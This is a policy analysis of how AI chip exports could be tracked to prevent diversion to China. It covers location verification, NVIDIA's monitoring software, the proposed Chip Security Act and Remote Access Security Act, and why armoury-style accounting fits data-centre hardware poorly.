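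A data centre may also have good reasons to keep its chips off the internet, such as protecting medical or military data. Its owner could run a landmark inside the building, but an inspector would then have to check that nobody had moved the landmark along with the chips.

Timing a chip's replies can't show who is using it. Tech Policy Press gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which might serve an American company's regional customers or belong to a training cluster run by an intermediary with ties to China. The chip's reply would be the same in either case. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) describes a report that NVIDIA now requires neoclouds, firms that buy GPUs and rent out the computing power, to list their customers before it allocates them any chips.

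### Tests on real chips

Engineers have built a rudimentary version of location reporting for NVIDIA's H100, according to Avellar and Grunewald. In a Heritage Foundation commentary, *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, Dorsey (2026) treats that demonstration as a reason to adopt the method. The prototype shows that the method can work on existing chips, but it is weak evidence that it would work across millions of chips whose owners may not cooperate.

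*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* reports locating a rented B200, a recent NVIDIA chip, to within 79 km, and a rented V100, which dates from 2017, to within 298 km. The B200's location was more accurate because the chip had more landmarks nearby. The test used a physical fingerprint of each chip instead of a signing key, which could be useful for chips that have no key or whose provider doesn't let customers use it. The test didn't cover providers who try to cheat.

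CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A signal travels that distance and back in about a third of a millisecond. This accuracy is usually enough to identify the country but not the building, so a company could move its servers from a declared data centre to an undeclared one across town, and a landmark could not reliably measure the change.

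### NVIDIA's own software

In December 2025, NVIDIA announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that customers can choose to install to monitor their chips across several data centres. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026), NVIDIA confirmed that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but the company would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling.

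On 30 November 2026, three days before Jensen Huang testified to the Senate, NVIDIA said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, but gave no start date. The software is free (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* had already described a report that cloud providers in that region must join a monitoring programme to become official partners.

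EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs and combines reply times with telemetry, the operating data that servers send. Telemetry is weaker evidence than a signed reply because the owner controls the server that sends it. The tool also covers only a small share of controlled chips, since companies sell millions of them a year. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with the CSET researcher Jacob Feldgoise, cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 chips to China in 2024 and 2025.

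The new rule also depends on how a customer describes itself. The customer in the Supermicro case allegedly claimed to be buying for itself, and a buyer like that may not count as a neocloud.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act, introduced by Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga in May 2025, would require location verification on exported AI chips. The first version gave the Commerce Department 180 days to impose the requirement. A draft that July, published as the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), extended the deadline to a year and added physical audits to the acceptable methods.

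The most recent full text from the House is the one in Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which Huizenga offered in June as an addition to the annual defence bill. It would make Commerce study the options, report to Congress within 210 days and issue a final rule within a year. Exporters would then have to secure each chip with a "chip security mechanism", which could be any of these:

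- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site
- periodic statements by an American company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that all its chips are accounted for
- timed replies to a landmark server
- another method that gives "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip

So a stocktake counts as verification, and an exporter might never have to time a chip's reply to check its location. The Commerce Department could require different methods for different regions or companies.

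The amendment doesn't specify who would carry out the audits, how they would choose which chips to check, or whether they would have to switch any on. An audit like the one that allegedly accepted Supermicro's replicas might qualify unless Commerce wrote stricter rules. Rehman (2026) also objects to the word "periodic" in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, because it doesn't require surprise visits. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise, but surprise visits are sound auditing practice. Commerce could still choose random dates, since the text doesn't forbid them.

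The reporting duty has become weaker. The version that the House committee passed in March, which Rehman quotes, calls for a rule requiring companies to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be. Under Huizenga's June text, the rule "may" include this requirement but doesn't have to. Location checks would be of little use to an inspector if nobody had to report failures.

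Commerce may also keep a record of each exported chip's location and user, but doesn't have to. None of the requirements apply to chips inside the United States, so they would miss servers that smugglers buy and relabel there, as in the alleged Houston case.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill 42–0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item on Senator Jim Banks' website, reported that the bill would join the Senate defence bill along with two others. One would ban sales of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months, and the other would restrict exports of chipmaking equipment.

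Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to this on 3 December. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that leaders in both chambers had already accepted the plan and that Scott's approval was the last one needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act will probably become law. It had not become law as of 4 December, and the final wording may differ from Huizenga's.

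### For and against

Supporters' main argument is that BIS has too few inspectors. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that quick checks of many chips would generate leads, so BIS could send its few officers to the suspicious sites. The cost looks modest. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million to develop and the landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. At the price in the alleged Thai order, $12.5 million would buy about 55 servers. CBO's official budget estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), is that BIS would need ten extra staff and $12 million up to 2031 under the March version of the bill.

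Some supporters also expect the Act to allow more exports. The July 2025 draft suggests that the United States could send partner countries larger shipments with less paperwork if it could check where the chips went. Under Huizenga's amendment, Commerce would recommend such changes, but they aren't guaranteed.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA and AMD, strongly opposes the bill. In March 2026 it called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat on the House science committee who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had privately said the company could do it. They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA didn't respond to the magazine. NVIDIA's decision to impose its own tool on neoclouds is better evidence, and it makes it hard to argue that tracking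 is infeasible. However, tracking is still untested against owners who want to cheat.

The industry also fears losing sales. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* quotes the association's warning that rushed legislation could undermine "global trust in American semiconductor technologies". Foreign buyers may well dislike chips that report to American servers, but they have few equally good alternatives. The same article describes a letter of support whose signatories include GeoComply, which sells location checks and so also has money at stake.

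The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that the mandate would give attackers new ways into the systems that use these chips. Any added software that answers outside messages is another target, and a flaw in mandatory software would affect every chip that runs it. The risk depends on the design, since a program that can only sign a number is much less dangerous than one that can send operating data or accept commands.

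The bill states only that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch, which would let someone disable a chip remotely, or anything else that limits what a chip can do. This is useful because it prevents officials from claiming that the Act orders them to demand one, but it isn't a ban. Supporters therefore overstate the text when they reply that the bill rules out the worst designs. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, for example, says that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches.

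### Where to send the inspectors

CSET compared physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software and several ways for a chip to report its location. It asked whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and timed replies currently meet all four criteria. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies did. That result depends partly on which scenarios the researchers thought plausible, and Feldgoise agrees that timed replies have serious limitations. CSET recommends using inspections to follow up.

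The two methods fit together if there is a register of which chips should be where:

*chips on the register − chips that answered from within range = chips to look for*

An inspector doesn't need to go and count a chip that sends a valid reply from within range, at least if the only question is which country the chip is in. For a large data centre that is running normally, these replies could replace most routine counting.

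A chip that doesn't report its location may have been diverted, or it may be broken, spare or switched off. Imagine 500 sites with 2,000 chips each, where 5 percent of chips are silent on any given day for ordinary reasons. Five of the sites have secretly sent all their chips to China. Of the 59,500 silent chips on the register, only 10,000, about 17 percent, have been diverted, so inspectors who looked for silent chips one by one would waste most of their time. But an honest site has about 100 silent chips and each of the five dishonest sites has 2,000, so inspectors who compared sites could expose the diversion with five visits.

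In practice the list would also include new data centres that haven't been switched on, and someone would have to open the crates. Smaller thefts would be harder to spot. A site that had sold 100 of its 2,000 chips would have about 195 silent ones, while a site that had sold none but had one 72-GPU rack out of service would have around 170.

To check chips that don't report their location, Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office. This works even if a chip is switched off or has no internet connection. Data centres already remove faulty chips, and in one group of 1,056 GPUs, technicians replaced about 0.45 percent a year. However, CSET rates mail-in inspections as not secure enough. To spot a replica, embassy staff would need the same signing test as an inspector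 in a warehouse. With some newer servers, the owner might also have to send a whole tray of four GPUs to prove that it still had one of them.

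## Where does commercial AI hardware differ from ordnance?

Arsenal accounting assumes that people can't use a weapon locked in an armoury abroad. AI chips can be used remotely, so a chip's signed replies can place it in Singapore while a company in Beijing is using it. Arsenal accounting also relies on a single owner, closed stores, slow turnover, items that keep one identity for life, and someone who can punish careless custodians. How many of these conditions AI hardware meets depends on who holds it.

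| Condition | Military armoury | Large cloud company | Server reseller | Small data centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single owner | Yes, the state | Mostly | Yes, but only until the sale | Often split between owner, lender and landlord |
| Somebody can punish the custodian | Commanders and military courts | Its employees, yes; the company depends on future supplies | Suppliers can cut it off, but a new firm can replace it | Suppliers can cut it off, if it wants more chips |
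| Closed store | Yes, but open to inspectors | Yes, and inspectors need permission | A warehouse with daily deliveries | Varies |
| Slow turnover | Decades | A few years | Days or weeks | A few years |
| Lasting identity | Number on the weapon's frame | Depends on repair records | Depends on what is in the box | Depends on repair records, which may be poor |
| Use requires possession | Yes | No | Yes, while the servers are boxed | No |

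Nobody can use a reseller's boxed servers without taking them away, so a physical count is most useful at its warehouse, though the firm may not exist next year. A large cloud company will still exist and probably knows where its servers are, but it rents them to people it never meets, so customer records matter more there.

### Owners and punishments

An army owns its rifles, the armoury and the ledger. In a data centre, one company may own the servers and another the building, while a bank has a claim on the equipment and tenants do the computing. Each party keeps the records it needs, so the landlord counts racks and the tenant tracks the hours it paid for. The Pentagon lost track of missiles it owned after they went into contractors' buildings, and the government usually owns neither the AI chips nor the buildings that house them.

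A commander can discipline a soldier who loses a rifle, but a government's main leverage over a foreign data centre is its power to block future chip purchases. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule includes a warning that data centres that keep serving restricted customers above the threshold without a licence will "face future export restrictions". A company that plans to expand will take that seriously, but one that already has all the chips it wants may not.

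Officials who could punish the diversion of AI chips sometimes have reasons to wait, such as preserving a trade truce, that an officer disciplining a soldier over a lost rifle rarely has to consider. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict chip exports to Megaspeed, the Singapore-based company suspected of diverting NVIDIA chips to China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report, says President Trump suggested that the Commerce Secretary might have held off to avoid a "blow up" with China.

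Data centres are closed stores, with guards, locks and cameras. But government inspectors, who can walk into an armoury, have to ask permission to enter a data centre.

### A stock that turns over

Companies sell millions of controlled AI chips a year, while the US armed forces have millions of firearms in total. A global chip register might therefore have to add as many chips every year or two as the armed forces have accumulated firearms over decades.

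The chips also leave service quickly. By February 2026, American data centres were retiring H200s, which NVIDIA had begun shipping only in 2024. A chip can be worth replacing while it still works, because a newer one does more with the same space and electricity.

If makers sell four million chips a year and each stays in service for five years, the stock settles at 20 million, and four million chips leave it every year. With a stock of 20 million rifles kept for 25 years each, only 800,000 would leave every year. Each item that leaves needs a write-off or a new custodian, and disposal was a weak point even in the Pentagon's records. If clerks recorded 99.9 percent of the four million disposals correctly, they would still lose track of 4,000 chips a year, about seven times the number needed to reach the licensing threshold in the November rule.

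### One failed module

A rifle has many replaceable parts, but its serial number is on the receiver, the frame that holds the firing mechanism, so it remains the same rifle when an armourer fits a new barrel. A server's serial number is on its case, which is among the cheapest parts, and technicians swap the chips that governments care about.

Suppose server 100 leaves the factory with GPUs 1 to 8. GPU 3 fails. A technician replaces it with GPU 9 from the spares cupboard and sends GPU 3 to a repairer, who fixes it and puts it in a different customer's server. If nobody updates the register, it still lists GPU 3 in server 100 and GPU 9 in the cupboard. Someone who counts only servers will find server 100 in place and miss the swap. If the police later find GPU 3 in Shenzhen, they will trace it through the register to a data centre that sent it for repair in good faith.

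Each GPU replacement requires three entries to keep the register accurate: the old GPU's removal, the new one's installation, and the old one's arrival at the repairer. Without these entries, errors build up at a rate that depends on how often GPUs need replacing. In the group of 1,056 GPUs mentioned earlier, technicians replaced about 0.45 percent a year. That group is small, and other chips may fail more often, so the table includes two higher assumed rates. If *r* is the yearly rate, the share of eight-GPU servers with at least one changed GPU after four years is 1 − (1 − *r*)³².

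| GPUs replaced per year | Replacements per year in a stock of one million | Servers with a changed GPU after four years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45% | 4,500 | 13% |
| 2% | 20,000 | 48% |
| 5% | 50,000 | 81% |

Even at the lowest rate, an inspector comparing the GPUs in four-year-old servers with the factory's list would find a mismatch in about one server in eight, with no fraud involved. At a rate of 5 percent, the list would be nearly useless. A register that isn't updated after repairs therefore becomes less useful for detecting substitution every year.

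Repairs also give a dishonest owner an excuse for missing GPUs. A data centre could report that 400 GPUs had failed, sell them, and show an inspector the paperwork. The repairer's receipts are a good check on this. If 0.45 percent of GPUs are replaced each year, a site with 16,000 would expect to replace about 72, so a claim of 400 would give the inspector reason to contact the repairer.

### Renting the chips without moving them

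A data centre can rent out a chip without moving it, whereas a rifle leaves the rack when a storekeeper lends it out. The customer logs in over the internet, sends a program and some data, and downloads the results. Stocktakes and location checks therefore give the same result before, during and after the rental.

Besides allegedly diverting chips, Megaspeed openly provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia, ABC News reports. Johnson mentions reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and NVIDIA. At the price in the alleged Thai order of 2023, $12 billion would buy about 53,000 servers with some 420,000 GPUs. At twice that price, it would buy about 210,000 GPUs. These conversions are crude, and some of the deals may not have gone through, but the figures suggest that a single rental company could have had more chips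 than the median estimate of all those smuggled to China in 2024.

If inspectors had counted those GPUs and found every one in its rack, that would have cleared Megaspeed of diversion, but Chinese companies could still have been using all of them around the clock. Until last month such use was largely legal, so Chinese developers who wanted computing power did not need to smuggle chips.

Customers can also keep the models they train on rented hardware. A tenant who trains a model for three months can download it and keep using it after the data centre closes the account, whereas a soldier who hands back a rifle can no longer shoot with it. Sastry and colleagues argue that trained models, like data and algorithms, are harder to control than hardware because people can copy and share them so easily. Cloud companies can cut off a customer at once, which is an advantage over rifles, but this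 only prevents further use of the hardware.

### What US law says about remote use

The November rule narrows the Commerce Department's old position that renting out computing power is not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The rule still regulates the movement of hardware, requiring a licence when a company ships or transfers chips that it knows will go into a data centre serving restricted customers above the threshold.

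A company is a restricted customer if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. More than 20 countries are under such an embargo, including China, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company is restricted. The rule also covers American chips inside foreign-made equipment, however small their share of its value, so a foreign server maker can't avoid it by building the chips into its own product.

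The rule is tied to shipments, so its legal basis looks weakest where nothing is being shipped. One case is a foreign data centre that already has its chips. Under the rule, that data centre needs a licence to keep serving restricted customers above the threshold, but Morrison Foerster call some of the government's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments "contestable". The other is a data centre in the United States. If a Chinese company rents chips there, nobody has exported them, so the rule doesn't obviously apply. Tang and Tran report that members of their expert group thought conditions on overseas data centres were "quite doable", because officials can attach them to the export, but that conditions on American data centres were legally harder.

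The threshold limits computing speed but not how long the chips are used. If each chip counts for just under 21,000 units, a data centre could rent 560 chips to restricted customers all year without a licence. Renting those customers 6,720 of the same chips for one month would far exceed the limit, although it would supply the same total amount of computing. Better algorithms also let developers do more with a given number of chips, so a fixed threshold gets looser over time unless officials revise it.

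Stricter conditions apply to the H200-class chips that the United States allows into China. Under the January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, a licence applicant must list any remote users who are in, or whose ultimate parent is based in, any of eight countries, including China, Russia and Iran. The buyer must also screen out unauthorised customers. For remote use, this list is the nearest equivalent in US law to the book that people sign each time they draw a weapon from an armoury. But the applicant makes the list before the chips arrive, and a cloud company's customers can change every week.

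### Two bills

Congress is considering a more direct approach in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act*, which would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access whether or not any hardware moves. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location. The definition applies only if the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Civil and criminal penalties would apply to people who provide or use unlawful access.

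The bill would cover the Virginia case, but it wouldn't ban any rentals by itself because Commerce would still have to write the rules. The definition includes negligent access, which might encourage customers and cloud companies to ask more questions. But the bill leaves the standard of proof for criminal cases unchanged.

The sponsor of the Remote Access Security Act, the New York Republican Michael Lawler, argued that export controls on hardware are only as strong as their weakest link. The House passed the bill 369–22 on 12 January 2026, after a 51–0 committee vote, according to Congressman Lawler's office. The Lobby's tracking page for the bill shows that it then went to the Senate Banking Committee. It had not become law by mid-November, and it wasn't among the three chip bills that Senator Banks' office said in July were joining the Senate defence bill. The November rule now does part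 of what the bill would do, which may make the bill seem less urgent.

The Cloud Security Act, a more modest proposal from June, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse of their services to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Josh Gottheimer, one of its two sponsors, says companies need legal clarity to do this. The bill could help companies that are worried about a customer but fear breaking a confidentiality agreement, though it would do little about those that prefer to keep the customer.

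### A ledger of hours

Storekeeping does have something to offer here, if the ledger counts hours of use as well as chips:

*chip-hours available = hours rented + owner's own use + idle and repair time*

A data centre with 1,000 chips has 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. It might report 500,000 rented, 150,000 used by its own staff, and 70,000 idle or under repair. An auditor can compare the rented hours with customers' bills. Electricity use provides an independent check on the idle hours, since a chip in an eight-GPU server accounts for about one kilowatt at full load. If a secret tenant had used the 70,000 "idle" hours, the site would have drawn up to 11 percent more power than its declared use implies.

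An owner who wanted to hide a tenant would do better to record the tenant's hours as its own use, because the power bill would then match the recorded hours. This is the same kind of fraud as the Storekeeper's false issue of gunpowder. To detect it, the auditor would have to check who was logged in or what the chips were doing.

That kind of monitoring burdens everyone else. Tang and Tran explain that, to find one customer behind many small accounts, a cloud company might have to compare when the accounts were active, how they paid and how they organised their work. Most of the customers it examined would be researchers, start-ups and ordinary businesses. Tang and Tran's group discussed limiting the strictest checks to the most advanced chips, such as NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, and leaving older hardware and routine work alone. That seems reasonable, since a customer who rents eight chips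 for a weekend is unlikely to be training a frontier model.

Tighter rules on renting computing power could also increase smuggling. Companies that can't rent will try harder to buy chips, and Tang and Tran warn that some of this demand could move to grey markets. So if the November rule works, physical stocktakes may become more important. Conversely, Chinese companies that can lawfully buy plenty of H200s may have less need to rent abroad.

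### Where chips are easier to track than rifles

Some differences make chips easier to track than rifles. Two companies designed nearly all AI chips in 2024, while rifles come from many makers and people can build them at home. Recent NVIDIA chips can also be identified by a cryptographic signature, whereas a rifle has only a stamped number that a thief can file off.

Servers also leave a longer money trail than rifles because they cost more. At the $227,000 price in the alleged Thai order, one server costs as much as 227 rifles at $1,000 each. An order for several hundred servers needs bank transfers, insurance and freight, and the people who handle each of these may keep records. The high price also makes servers more attractive to steal and gives smugglers more money to spend on false leases, bribes and replicas.

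AI hardware also differs from ordnance in its need for power. Sastry and colleagues call large-scale computing "detectable" because it takes thousands of chips in a data centre with a heavy electricity demand. The 570 or so chips that reach the licensing threshold would draw roughly 570 kilowatts at full load, as much as several hundred homes. A rifle can sit undetected in a cellar for years, and so can a chip that is switched off, but the chip does no useful work there and is going out of date.

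Probably the most underrated difference is that AI chips become outdated faster than weapons do. A rifle stolen in 1990 may be nearly as dangerous today, so the Army has to keep looking for it. An AI chip that disappeared in 2017 is slow by current standards, and the people keeping a register could reasonably stop looking for it. Sastry and colleagues caution that some specialised models with dangerous abilities need little computing power. Old chips could matter for longer for those models.

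### Who wants accurate records?

Owners of AI chips have good reasons to know where their chips are, while the Ordnance Office's underpaid clerks had no comparable stake in the accuracy of their books. A site with 2,000 servers at $227,000 each holds about $450 million of equipment, so losing 1 percent would cost about $4.5 million. Insurers, lenders and tax authorities may ask for an asset list, and a warranty claim usually requires the failed part's serial number. Cloud companies also meter use carefully because they bill by the hour.

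But these records protect the owner against theft by employees and outsiders, whereas in the typical diversion case the buyer itself sends the chips on. That buyer may know where every server is and not intend to tell anyone. Billing records have a similar limit, because a cloud company can confirm that a customer has paid without finding out who owns the customer. Owners' records are therefore a good source for a register when the owner is honest. When the owner isn't, they can still be useful to investigators who seize them.

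Sellers have an incentive not to question buyers closely, because uncovering a smuggler means losing a sale. On an order for 500 servers at $227,000 each, worth $113.5 million, a seller with a 10 percent margin would make about $11 million. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 set the maximum civil fine for a large deal at twice its value, here $227 million. If the seller cared only about money and faced only this fine, selling to a suspected smuggler would be profitable on average unless the chance of having to pay was above 5 percent. At a 50 percent margin, the threshold would be 25 percent.

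Real sellers also risk prison, the loss of export rights and a ruined reputation, so the calculation overstates the temptation. However, a diversion is more likely to be discovered than penalized, because investigators often have to prove what the seller knew. US export regulations count deliberate avoidance of the facts as knowledge, but it is harder to prove that a sales team avoided asking about something than that it ignored what it was told.

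NVIDIA's Jensen Huang admitted the smuggling at the December hearing but maintained that the company had complied with export controls (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Both can be true, since a seller can follow the rules and still supply a smuggler who deceives it. Huang blamed bad actors in a complex supply chain, but lawmakers didn't accept that explanation (Touchberry, 2026, *Huang faces bipartisan criticism for claiming ignorance on China chip exports*).

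The dates in the Megaspeed case suggest that a government request for sales records can prompt a seller to act. Commerce had been investigating since 2024 but asked NVIDIA for its Megaspeed sales records only in May 2025, according to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments quoted by ABC News. The next month, NVIDIA put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents and Singapore police checked Megaspeed's sites. NVIDIA may have had other reasons for the timing.
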